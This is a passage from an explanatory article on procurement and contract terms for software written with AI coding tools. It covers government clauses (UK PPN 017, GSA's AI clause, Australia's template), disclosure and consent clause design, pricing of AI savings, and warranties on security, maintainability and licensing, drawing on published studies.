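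The example questions are for information only, so officials should not score them or take the answers into account when they assess a tender. The government also warns officials not to use the questions to discriminate against particular suppliers. Officials may ask and score other questions about AI if these are relevant to the contract and comply with procurement law, but they must explain the scoring in the tender documents.

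If the answer is not scored, a firm that admits to using an agent should not lose marks for it, so it has less reason to lie. A bidder may still suspect that its answer will influence the official reading its tender, but admitting to using an agent is safer when officials are not allowed to hold it against the bidder.

If the answer turns out to be false, an agency that followed the guidance will struggle to undo the contract for misrepresentation, because it was not supposed to consider the answer when it chose the firm. It could argue instead that a truthful answer would have led it to ask for different contract terms, which is how paragraph 11 suggests using the answers. The Procurement Act also lets authorities exclude a supplier from future contracts if it gained an unfair advantage by giving misleading information, but an unscored answer is very unlikely to have given the supplier one.

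PPN 017 doesn't require suppliers to update their answers. A firm can truthfully state in its tender that it doesn't use AI, then adopt a coding agent a month after signing the contract. The agency needs a contract term requiring the supplier to report such a change, and PPN 017 has no model clause for this.

### The American clause that nearly covered everything

GSA released two public drafts of its clause, 552.239-7001, in 2026. It issued the first on 6 March as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts with commercial suppliers (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

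The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required a contractor to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of winning it. The contractor also had to say whether anyone had modified or configured each system to comply with a foreign or commercial regulatory framework, and to give 30 days' notice of any planned material change. A contractor that knowingly gave false answers might have faced the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss if the falsehood was material to payment.

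The March draft is unclear on whether it would have covered the licensing firm. GSA told contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, to put the clause in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", and a system that prints fishing licences is not an AI capability. But once the clause was in a contract, the contractor would have had to disclose any AI it used to do the work. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) took the broader view, that GSA wanted the clause in any contract where the contractor either provided AI to the government or used it to do the work. On that view, the firm would have had to list its assistant and its agent.

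The rest of the draft made little sense for a coding tool. It banned AI systems with any component developed by a non-American entity, which would have ruled out an assistant running on a French model. It also defined "Government Data" to include everything an AI system generated in performing the contract, and gave the government full ownership of it. Each suggestion a developer accepted would have belonged to the government. Buyers of custom software often want to own the code, but this definition would have covered even an ordinary login function that the firm wanted to reuse for its next client, and the firm would have had to delete its copy at the end of the contract.

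The "eyes off" rule had the oddest result. It restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary to provide the AI system or respond to incidents. Applied literally to code, it would have discouraged developers from reading what their agent had written. GSA can't have intended that, and its drafters were evidently thinking of a chatbot that handles officials' documents, where a contractor's staff should not read the conversations.

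### Is a coding assistant incidental?

GSA published a heavily revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The new version applied only when a large language model would process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose function was "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured".

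The case for exempting the licensing firm is that the agency is buying a licensing system, which would do the same things if people had typed every line. Alston & Bird (2026) explained the exception as covering a model that is a secondary, nonessential part of the main product or service, and a coding assistant is not part of the finished product.

The case for including it starts with the June draft's definitions, which still counted any content that a model generated in performing the contract as government data. A coding assistant therefore produced government data whenever it wrote a line of the licensing system, even if nobody had pasted in a confidential record. That would seem to bring the firm within the clause unless the exception applied, and GSA had not defined "incidental". If an agent wrote most of the code and the firm could not have met its deadline without it, a cautious contracting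 officer might doubt that the agent was incidental to the work, especially if the agency was paying for programmers' time rather than a finished system.

The exemption is the better reading, because the exception was about what the government was buying. But lawyers advising contractors did not treat the point as settled. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) described the draft as governing contractors that were "providing or using" language models. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), told contractors that planned to use models in performing contracts to review the draft.

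According to Wiley, a contractor covered by the clause had to obtain signed statements, called attestations, that the requirements were in place. These had to come from the model's developer, its operator, the company that integrated it and the service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to companies that might not be party to the main contract. The licensing firm, which pays a monthly subscription for its assistant, has no means of making the AI company sign an attestation.

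### What contractors objected to

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of companies that sell to the government, made the most direct objection on coding tools in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that without a definition of "incidental", contracting officers would apply the clause broadly, including to employees' routine use of AI for drafting, research and "code assistance". It asked GSA for a clear test that would exclude tools a contractor uses to produce a deliverable, if the contract does not call for an AI capability.

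The Coalition also expected officers to add the clause to umbrella contracts as a precaution, before knowing whether an order would involve a language model. It objected that the government would own a model's output even when it drew on the contractor's own material. For the licensing firm, that material might be a library of code it had spent years building, which the assistant had read and adapted. The Coalition also doubted that contractors could certify how a commercial model had been configured for foreign laws, because AI companies typically do not tell their customers.

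Its members sell to the government and would prefer fewer duties, but their complaint about the definition was right. Alston & Bird report that speakers at GSA's public listening session on 14 July raised it too. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, asked for a clearer scope and a phased start, and PSC (2026) warned that the compliance burden could fall hardest on small businesses, which would include the firm in the example.

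Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the largest companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to a requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles". These issues concerned them more than a supplier's duty to tell the government about its coding tools.

### The final text

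GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own published rules across a group of contracts. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that governs these deviations, allows contracting staff to use the new wording immediately. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officers may also add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause became mandatory on 19 October. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is to follow, so the wording may change again.

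The Coalition got most of what it wanted on coding tools, because the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. According to Wiley's alert on the final text, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause is "self-deleting", meaning it drops out of the contract by its own terms, when the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. An AI company hosts the licensing firm's assistant, so someone could argue it isn't an internal system. But Will describes the test as whether the government receives or has access to the tool, and the fisheries agency does neither.

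A contracting officer can still bring internal tools within the clause by identifying them. For the licensing system, this would impose rules about protecting data in AI products, which suit an agency's chatbot far better than a programmer's code editor. It would be simpler to use the contract's statement of work to ask the firm for a list of its AI tools.

The protection of data in prompts has also narrowed. If a developer pastes licence holders' records into an internal assistant, the firm may have broken the contract's ordinary privacy and confidentiality terms, but the AI clause appears not to apply. The same exclusion that spares the firm pointless paperwork leaves this gap in a clause that GSA wrote to safeguard government data.

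The terms have also been eased for contractors covered by the clause. GSA has capped their liability for the cost of removing a model after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value, although it can suspend use of the model at any time. Subcontractors must now accept the terms only if they handle government data. Most of the praise and worry about the changes concerned political bias. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcoming the near disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles". The Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director still worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

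### Why rules for buying AI leave the question open

The American clause ended up as a rule for buying AI, and Australia also has a detailed contract for that purpose. The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is well over a hundred pages long. Agencies can use it to buy an existing AI system as a cloud service, or to have a supplier adapt or build one. The DTA says the template is suitable only for those purchases.

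This document is thorough, but it does not cover AI-written software. Its headings include human oversight, testing, source code and logging, which the fisheries agency might want, but they refer to an AI system that an agency is buying. Human oversight there means that people can monitor the system as it runs and step in, and a "circuit breaker" clause is about switching the system off. The licensing system has no AI to oversee or switch off. The fisheries agency would instead want a person to have read the AI agent's code before delivery. Logs of an AI system in operation would also not show what the developers' agent did while it was writing the software.

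An agency could still copy a few parts of the template. Like the four model clauses, it forbids the seller to use banned AI systems, and its general terms on audit, confidentiality and supply chain security would suit any software contract. But the agency would need clause 1.1 to learn that the developers use an assistant.

The same gap exists when an agency does buy AI. Suppose the fisheries agency adds a chatbot to its order to tell people which licence they need. The contract now has rules for the model's training data, fairness and errors. But a chatbot also needs a lot of ordinary software, such as code that stores conversations, checks who is logged in and connects to the licence database. The firm's agent may well write that code too, and the rules for AI products do not require the firm to disclose this.

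## How should a disclosure clause be worded, and should the buyer's consent be needed?

Most private buyers have no model clause to copy. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI terms rarely appear in publicly filed agreements, based on a search of more than 670 technology contracts signed since the start of 2023. Practical Law's *General Contract Clauses*, a set of standard wording for American lawyers, includes a template for ordinary services in which the supplier promises either to use no AI or to use only the AI it has identified, on agreed conditions. Few software firms could keep a promise to use no AI, so most buyers will need a list of permitted AI and will have to decide what goes on it.

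### Keeping spell-checkers out and coding agents in

HWL Ebsworth describes AI as an engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined objectives without explicit programming. That definition is fine for a presentation but too broad for a contract, where it would cover email spam filters and many spell-checkers. A supplier bound by it would either report every such tool, making its coding agent hard to spot in the list, or decide for itself which tools the buyer meant.

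Access * Ability permits spell-checking, basic search and calculators, prohibits code generation, and requires approval for anything in between. Its sample wording permits a spell-checker only if it runs locally and sends no confidential information to anyone else. This limit is sensible because the only real danger in a spell-checker is that it could leak the text.

Naming products doesn't work well either, because one product can combine conventional software with AI features that users can switch on and off (EM Law, 2026). A conventional code editor, for example, can contain an AI agent. The definition should therefore cover features, and describe them by what they do. "A feature that uses a generative model to write, change, test or review code" includes agents and modern autocomplete, but not compilers or the older kind of autocomplete that only lists the names of existing functions.

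Vague permissions cause trouble, as vague definitions do. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed 100 freelancers AI policies that real clients had written. The freelancers tended to think they could do more than the client meant when a policy banned AI or allowed it only for "minor tasks", and less when it encouraged AI. Some of the "no AI" policies allowed AI for administrative work or drafts. These freelancers did many kinds of work, not just programming, but "minor" is just as unclear to a programmer. Hwang and colleagues recommend listing specific tasks, with examples of what is and isn't allowed.

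### What to report, and when

For each tool, the buyer needs to know its name, the type of account, the tasks and the data it receives. The account type is easy to forget, but it can determine whether the provider trains its models on that data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train its models on data from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ versions of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise accounts were not affected. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* says this data includes prompts, code snippets, file names and the structure of whole projects. A supplier that reports only "GitHub Copilot" has therefore left out the most important fact. Asking whether the supplier pays for the tool isn't enough, because Pro is a paid plan.

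Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* lets staff use Copilot on the university's code only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. Personal plans need advance written approval, and model training must be switched off on them.

The share of the work that AI did is harder to report, because a developer who accepts a suggestion and rewrites half of it can only guess at a percentage. It is more useful to ask, for each part of the system, whether AI mainly wrote it and which person reviewed it. Michalsons, a law firm, would also have the supplier explain the specific techniques and algorithms behind its AI. A six-person software firm can't do this for a commercial model, and would probably copy a description from the AI company's website.

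The supplier should list its AI use in the bid, so the buyer can compare prices fairly, and again in the contract, so the buyer can enforce it. After that, the supplier should report changes. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting for AI in financial services outsourcing* recommends a minimum notice period before any change of model or version. That suits a bank whose service runs on the model, but a software firm doesn't control when the operator of its coding assistant updates the model. For coding tools, it is better to require notice when the supplier starts using a new tool or account type, or uses AI for a new task or kind of data.

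The supplier should deliver the last report with the software. Michalsons would make the disclosure a deliverable, due before the work it describes, so that the client doesn't find it has already paid for something it can't use.

### Subcontractors and silence

A supplier can disclose its subcontractors' AI use only if it knows about it, and they may not volunteer the information. Of the 41 freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only when a client asked. One took a client's failure to mention AI as "a silent 'yes'". The terms that extend the disclosure duty to subcontractors should therefore require the supplier to ask them about AI. The duty should also cover AI use by anyone who works on the deliverables, since "the supplier's use of AI" arguably leaves out a freelancer's.

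Access * Ability calls for harsh remedies for unauthorised use. The client could end the contract without giving the supplier a chance to put things right, and make the supplier pay for people to redo the work. The client could also claim a fixed sum for each incident, known as liquidated damages, because actual loss is hard to prove. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a large payment for an unlisted autocomplete feature would look like a punishment instead.

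Harsh remedies also discourage suppliers from admitting violations. In Hwang and colleagues' surveys, clients who banned AI still expected freelancers to tell them about violations, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because speaking up would only prove misconduct. A clause should therefore treat a supplier that reports its own mistake much more gently than one that hides it. If a report is missing, the buyer can hold back the milestone payment until it arrives.

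### Four designs

| Design | What the supplier must do | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Nothing in particular | Low-risk work with no confidential data | The buyer learns nothing |
| Notice | Report its tools and any changes | Buyers that want information more than control | The buyer can't refuse |
| Consent per tool | Wait for approval of every tool | Small teams and sensitive projects | Delay, and approvals that mean little |
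| Consent for listed uses | Report every tool, and wait only for risky uses | Most bespoke software | The list can miss a risk |

Buyers often give suppliers general permission to use AI without realizing it. HWL Ebsworth's example of "problematic" wording lets the supplier decide how to do the work and use its own tools, systems and subcontractors. Its replacement forbids any AI use without the customer's prior written consent. Morgan Lewis' *Cracking AI and Outsourcing Conundrums, Part 3* (2024) described policies at many companies that already barred suppliers from using generative AI without written consent. Some also required prior notice of any capabilities the supplier added.

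### The buyers' case for consent

The best argument for requiring the buyer's consent is that notice may come too late to protect data. If a developer pastes tenant records into a chatbot, telling the buyer afterwards won't get them back. Practical Law has a separate standard clause for this, which forbids the supplier to use customer data as AI input or in prompts without prior authorisation.

A clause that requires only notice also leaves the buyer in a weak position if it objects to what the supplier discloses. The buyer can complain or end the contract, and neither is attractive halfway through a project. A consent requirement lets the buyer refuse before the supplier uses AI, when refusing is less disruptive.

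Access * Ability adds that clients choose firms for their named experts and track record. A client may be paying senior consultants' rates for the output of a twenty-dollar monthly subscription. This argument is persuasive if the client chose the firm for a particular engineer, but much less so if it chose the lowest bid.

A consent requirement helps only if someone on the buyer's side can judge the supplier's requests to use AI. A procurement officer who has never seen a coding agent will probably approve all of them or refuse all of them. Blanket approval adds delay without protecting the buyer, while refusing every request means the supplier must do the project without AI, at a price it may have set expecting to use it.

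### Is consent unworkable?

Barbezieux and Cisse (2026), two lawyers at the international firm Linklaters, argue in *What should my contract say about AI?* that requiring the buyer's consent for every use of AI usually fails. They say AI is now built into standard platforms that change often, so suppliers can't easily isolate it or switch it off, and asking for consent each time can bring work to a standstill. They add that such clauses address AI in general and rarely separate risky uses from harmless ones.

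For coding tools, the practical half of this objection is weaker when the supplier is a small firm, which has few AI tools to list and can easily switch many of them off. For example, JetBrains' *Full Line code completion* describes a feature that suggests whole lines of code and can be disabled with one checkbox. The objection is much stronger for a contractor with thousands of developers and hundreds of clients that each have their own list of approved tools.

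Their point about missing the risk is stronger, and Copilot is a good example. A buyer that approves "GitHub Copilot" has approved both accounts whose operator may train on the code and accounts whose operator may not, so the approval does not reduce the risk that the code will be used for training.

Barbezieux and Cisse would require consent only where strictly necessary, such as for AI that produces client-facing output with little human review. They would exempt "incidental" use, defined by objective criteria such as whether the client receives the output and how closely people oversaw it, rather than by which tool was used. They don't count a use as incidental if the tool generates a substantial part of a deliverable "without meaningful human input or transformation".

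This works for research notes but is awkward for software. When an agent writes a module and a developer reads it for ten minutes and changes two lines, it is hard to say whether the human input was meaningful. The supplier will decide, and it has an incentive to say it was. "Incidental" may well be as vague as "minor". A buyer can avoid the argument by listing the uses of AI it wants disclosed.

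Barbezieux and Cisse also recommend "closed" AI systems, which run in the supplier's own segregated environment and share no customer data with third parties. Read strictly, this would rule out most coding agents, because the AI company hosts them, even on business accounts. Solicitors Journal has a more realistic test for code, which allows only approved tools under enterprise agreements that exclude customer data from training. Anything that must stay in-house, such as live personal data, can have a stricter rule.

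They are right to be careful about bans on using client data to "train or improve" AI. A firm might write standing instructions that tell its agent how the client's project is laid out, and a broad ban could forbid this even though it trains no model. They suggest allowing such tuning if it leaves the underlying model unchanged, benefits no other client and stays inside a closed system. They would also ask the supplier for a plain explanation, such as "no model training" or "configuration only", that a buyer without a technical team can use.

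### Disclosure that nobody notices

A supplier can satisfy a loosely worded clause without telling the buyer anything useful. Mike Young Law, the site of an American software lawyer, advises developers to disclose AI-generated code in a way that avoids "setting off red flags". It recommends that the developer's contract reserve the right to use multiple resources, including subcontractors, open-source code, public domain code and other third-party code "such as AI-generated code". Young expects the client to skim the contract, and says the client can't later argue that the developer concealed anything.

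Young tells developers to disclose their use of AI and to check AI code for copyright problems, which is more than many do. But a client would learn from the disclosure only that the developer might use some AI at some point. That is too little to act on, so the use still counts as undisclosed.

Better wording can close most of this gap. The contract should say that AI use counts as disclosed only if the supplier lists it in a named schedule sent to a named person, and that this rule overrides general wording elsewhere. The schedule should list the tools the supplier does use, because a list of tools it "may use" could name forty products without showing which ones it uses. Michalsons suggests that the client's team confirm receipt before a disclosure counts. The confirmation should cover receipt only, or the supplier may later present it as consent.

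Before signing a supplier's standard contract, a buyer should search it for "tools", "resources" and "third-party", because a general permission that covers AI without naming it is most likely to use those words.

### Who keeps the saving

Outlook Business' *AI Pushes IT Services to Outcome-Based Deals as Clients Demand Results* lists typical time-based rates of $50 an hour for a developer and $25 for a tester. The client pays more the longer the project runs, so a supplier whose AI agent cuts the hours is tempted to bill for the hours the work used to take.

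Thomson Reuters explains that under Formal Opinion 512, an American Bar Association ethics opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour should charge only for time reasonably spent, even if AI did the drafting. Lawyers may still agree to other kinds of fee. Programmers have no equivalent professional rule, so a time-based contract should state that the supplier will bill only for hours its people worked.

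Suppose a firm estimates a project at 800 days and £500 a day, or £400,000, and an AI agent cuts the work to 600 days. If the firm bills honestly by the day, the client pays £300,000. Under a fixed price, the client still pays £400,000 and the firm keeps the difference. A gainshare clause, which splits savings between the two, would bring the price to £350,000 if they shared equally. But the clause relies on the original estimate, and a firm that expects to use an agent can inflate that estimate and then share a saving that never existed.

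Large clients do get terms that share AI savings. Ishwarbharath and colleagues report that Cognizant agreed in February to split AI-related savings with Daimler Truck, according to people familiar with the deal. Pinsent Masons' *AI moves the dial on addressing tech change in outsourcing contracts* explains that these terms are hard to run because the customer has to see enough of the supplier's finances to know what it saved, and suppliers dislike showing them. Customers can also compare the price with the market every few years, but the result often isn't binding. These tools suit a ten-year outsourcing deal, but on a one-year project the buyer will usually do better with several bids and a fixed price for each milestone.

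Competition can also lead suppliers to pass savings on without any clause. The Daily Brief's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model?* reports that the finance chief of Infosys, a large Indian IT company, told investors that productivity gains "will get passed back to the client largely". HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* (2026) reports that companies increasingly reopen IT contracts within two years of signing. A small buyer with one bidder has far less power to renegotiate.

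A buyer that insists on human-only work gives up the saving from AI. In the example, 800 days of human work cost a third more than 600 days with an agent. Demands from Persistent Systems' clients for the same work at 25% to 30% less imply a similar premium, of roughly 33% to 43%, if they reflect what AI saves. That premium may be worth paying for a small, sensitive component, but it is high for a booking form.

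### One clause and three events

Suppose the housing association from the repairs project hires the same firm to build a rent accounting system over twelve months, at a fixed price for each milestone. A freelancer will write the tenants' mobile app. The contract could include this clause:

> 1. An "AI tool" is software, or a feature of software, that uses a generative model to write, change, test or review code, or to draft or summarise project documents. Spelling and grammar checks that run on the user's own computer are not AI tools.
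> 2. The Tool List must show every AI tool that anyone uses on the project, with its account type, tasks and data. The Supplier must update the list five working days before anyone uses a new tool, or uses a listed tool for a new task or with new data.
> 3. Nobody may do any of the following without the Client's written consent: (a) give an AI tool personal data, passwords or access to a live system; (b) use an AI tool whose operator may train models on project material or is not required to keep it secret; (c) deliver payment or login code that an AI tool wrote and no named developer has reviewed.
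> 4. With each milestone, the Supplier must deliver a signed statement of which parts AI tools mainly wrote and who reviewed them. The Client need not pay until it has the statement.
> 5. This clause covers subcontractors and freelancers. The Supplier must bind them to it and is responsible for what they do.
> 6. Only the Tool List and the milestone statements count as disclosure. General wording elsewhere is neither disclosure nor consent.
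> 7. The Supplier must report a breach within five working days of finding it, or within one day if it involves personal data. If it does so, it may fix the breach at its own cost. If the Supplier knowingly conceals a breach, the Client may end the contract.

In month five, the firm adopts a new coding agent on a business account that excludes training on customer data. It adds the agent to the list and starts using it a week later, without waiting for an answer. But agents read files on their own, and the developers keep the live database password in the project folder, so the firm must move the password or ask for consent. Under a consent-per-tool clause, the association would probably have approved the agent by name, and nobody would have thought about the password.

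In month eight, the freelancer can't find a bug in the mobile app and pastes the code and six tenants' records into a free chatbot. Perrin (2026), writing for the law firm Kingsley Napley, says AI commonly enters businesses this way, when someone adopts a tool whose terms nobody has read. The chatbot isn't on the list, and its operator may train on the personal data it has received. The supplier is in breach even though it didn't know the freelancer had used the chatbot.

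The firm finds out when it asks the freelancer for the milestone statement, and then has one day to tell the association. The deadline is short because UK law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious personal data breach to the regulator. The freelancer can delete the conversation and ask the operator to erase the records, but can't undo the disclosure. If the freelancer lies, the firm will sign a false statement in good faith, and the clause won't reveal the disclosure.

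An update in month ten could switch on autocomplete in a developer's editor. This is realistic because JetBrains includes whole-line completion in its IntelliJ IDEA editor and turns it on by default. The feature runs on the developer's own computer and sends no code over the internet, but it uses a generative model to write code. The firm therefore breaches the clause when the developer accepts the first suggested line, even though nobody chose to adopt the tool.

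The clause is too strict about AI features that arrive in updates, and one more sentence would fix it: "If an update switches on an AI feature, the Supplier has ten working days to list it or switch it off." The extra time should apply only to the Tool List. If the new feature sends code to an operator that may train on it, the supplier needs consent before anyone uses it, so it should check what each update has switched on before its developers go back to work.

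## What can a supplier promise about AI-written code?

From a disclosure clause, the buyer learns how the supplier works, but not whether the code is good or whether the buyer can safely use it, so buyers also ask for warranties. A supplier can sign any warranty, so a buyer should ask whether a careful supplier could know that the promise is true, and how the buyer would find out if it were false.

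| Warranty | What it promises | Can a careful supplier know it is true? | Test that could expose a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person read the code before delivery | Yes, if it records who reviewed what, but not how well they understood it | Ask the named reviewer to explain a part the buyer picks |
| Security | The software has no serious vulnerabilities | Only for the flaws it has looked for | An independent scan and an attempted break-in |
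| Maintainability | Another developer can change the software at reasonable cost | Partly | An outside developer makes a small change |
| No infringement | The code copies nobody's protected work | No | A code-matching scan, which finds only close copies |
| Licence compliance | The software respects the licences of any open-source code in it | Yes for whole packages, no for snippets from an AI tool | A check of the package list, and the same scan |
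| Ownership | The buyer gets copyright it can enforce | Not for parts that AI mainly wrote | None |
| No AI at all | Nobody used AI to write the code | Only for people and tools it controls | None that is reliable |

### Human review

HWL Ebsworth suggests that suppliers who use AI should promise "appropriate" human review before delivery. That wording leaves the supplier to decide how much review is enough. A promise that a named developer has read each part is easier to check, because the system that stores the supplier's code usually records who approved each change. But an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues showing that developers skip careful review of AI code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

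Nobody can tell from the running software whether a person read the code, but a buyer can check whether a supplier's warranty that someone did is plausible. Suppose a firm delivers 15,000 new lines at the end of a four-week milestone and names one reviewer. At 300 lines an hour for five hours a day, reading them would take ten working days. If the reviewer also billed fifteen of the twenty working days for meetings and programming, the warranty is hard to believe.

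### How often AI-written code is defective

A buyer who asks for secure code will want to know whether AI makes it less secure. Liu and colleagues studied 302,600 AI-written changes to 6,299 public GitHub projects, using data up to March 2026. They counted a change as AI-written only if the project's records named an AI tool, for example in the author's email address or a "Co-authored-by" line. They ran static analysis tools, which look for risky patterns without running the program, on the files before and after each change, and attributed problems to the AI only if they were on lines the change had touched.

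About 9% of the AI-written changes introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", meaning code that may work but is harder to maintain. Another 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. The 28,931 errors were concentrated in 1,650 changes, averaging about 18 each. The AI tools fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

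The study doesn't compare AI code with human code. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so unlabelled code might not be human. A buyer therefore can't learn from the study whether a supplier's agent writes worse code than its staff would. The study also leaves out unrecorded AI use, which is the kind most likely to worry a buyer. When the team checked 99 of the flagged problems by hand, about 86% were real and the rest were false alarms.

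Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with human-written code. They found code that developers had labelled with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece with code of similar length, in the same language and project, from before the project's first known use of AI. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files. A security scanner gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52.

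This is good news for suppliers, but the sample may make AI-written code look better than it is, because developers who label their AI code may be more careful than those who don't. ChatGPT was the most common tool in the study, and the AI changes were smaller than the human ones. That suggests developers were pasting in one function at a time, so the study is weak evidence about an agent that writes a whole module.

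In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took human-written functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C, gave AI models the written description of each one, and compared the AI code with the human code across 787,562 pairs. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security problems than the human code, and they were more severe. In C, it had fewer high-severity problems.

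Mao and colleagues found the reverse for high-risk warnings, with AI code doing worse than human code in C and better in Python and Java. The studies used different scanners, which may explain part of the disagreement. Improta and colleagues also tested what the models produced, while Mao and colleagues tested code that a developer had chosen to keep and perhaps edited. If that is the main reason for the disagreement, a buyer should care more about how the supplier's developers review and edit AI code than about which model they use.

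Some of the more alarming figures come from unreviewed code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Wessling's finding that 45% of samples from AI models failed security tests. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's study of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness. The GitHub files are closer to what a buyer might receive, but still not very close, because many public projects would never be sold.

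All of these studies used older models than developers use now. Improta and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. About two-thirds of its answers had defects, and about a third had security problems. They chose these tasks because they tend to produce bad code, so both rates should be lower in an ordinary project.

### A security warranty that a supplier can keep

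At the rate Mao and colleagues found, a system of 20,000 lines would have about ten high-risk warnings, whether people or AI wrote it. Some would be false alarms, but a supplier that promised software "free from vulnerabilities" would probably be in breach on delivery. The supplier also could not verify that promise, because no scan finds every flaw.

A careful supplier can promise that it has run a named scanner and either fixed each high-risk finding or explained in writing why it is harmless. It can also promise to fix serious flaws that come to light within a stated period. The buyer can test the first promise by running a different scanner.

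Scanners are bad at finding mistakes in rules specific to one system. The housing association's repairs system should never show one tenant another tenant's reports, but that rule isn't built into a scanner. The association can log in as one tenant and try to open another's report, or pay a specialist to try to break in. Both tests work as well on human-written code as on AI-written code.

### Maintainability

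A maintainability warranty should promise that a competent developer who didn't write the system can change it at reasonable cost. If a contract instead limited the complexity of each function, AI code would often pass easily. Improta and colleagues found that AI functions were about half as long as human ones and had about half as many branches. They warn that short code may not handle errors and unusual cases. They also found that complexity scores added little information after accounting for function size.

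The most common problem Liu and colleagues found, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error in the same way. Code like this can look tidy while hiding failures. If the repairs system failed to save a tenant's report, the tenant might still see a message thanking them for sending it.

Problems may also take time to appear. Mao and colleagues found little difference between AI and human code in the first week after a change, but over 30 and 90 days the AI code needed more follow-up changes, mostly in a minority of cases. A 90-day period for free repairs would therefore protect a buyer better than a two-week one.

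The best acceptance test is to hire an outside developer for a day or two to make a small change, such as adding a category of urgent repair with its own deadline. If the developer spends most of the first day looking for where the system sets deadlines, the code probably doesn't meet the warranty. The association should run this test at an early milestone, while the firm still has time to improve the code.

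### Copied code and open-source licences

Using AI makes it harder for a supplier to check that its code meets a warranty against infringement. Developers generally know whether they copied the code they typed themselves, but they can't tell whether an AI suggestion repeats something from the model's training data, which they have never seen. Suppliers may therefore offer the warranty only "to the best of our knowledge". HWL Ebsworth warns that wording like this can remove almost all the protection an indemnity gives. It does much the same to a warranty, because a supplier that knows nothing about the training data would hardly ever be in breach.

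An unqualified promise is useful because it makes the supplier bear a risk that neither side can measure. But the buyer shouldn't take it as evidence that anyone has checked.

Licence compliance is easier to check for whole packages. The supplier can list each open-source package it included and its licence. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) explains that permissive licences usually require only attribution, unlike copyleft licences such as the GPL, and that code with no explicit licence is also a serious legal risk. A buyer who checks only for copyleft would miss unlicensed code.

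Copyleft code in the repairs system could also cause trouble even if the association never passed the software on. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) explains that the AGPL, a stricter version of the GPL, covers software that people use over a network. If the system contained AGPL code, letting tenants report repairs through a website could trigger the duty to share the code.

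Buyers can scan delivered code for matches with public projects. A match is useful evidence of copying, but the absence of one proves much less. Traditionally, a company that wanted its own version of a copyleft program used "clean-room" engineering, in which one team studied the original and wrote a specification, and a second team that had never seen the original wrote the new code. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* points out that a coding agent can do both jobs at once. It can read the original and then write code that looks quite different, so a low similarity score doesn't show that the new code is independent.

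This has already caused a dispute. In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and changed its licence from weak copyleft to the permissive MIT licence. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats the case as an example of how AI can be used to launder code out of its licence, though Blanchard's stated reasons were speed and getting the library included in Python itself.

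A supplier can reasonably promise that nobody asked an AI tool to rewrite an existing project, or gave it copyleft source code to work from, without the buyer's consent. It is less able to promise that its AI agent never looked up copyleft code online, unless it blocks the agent's internet access or checks the agent's logs.

### What the courts have decided about coding assistants

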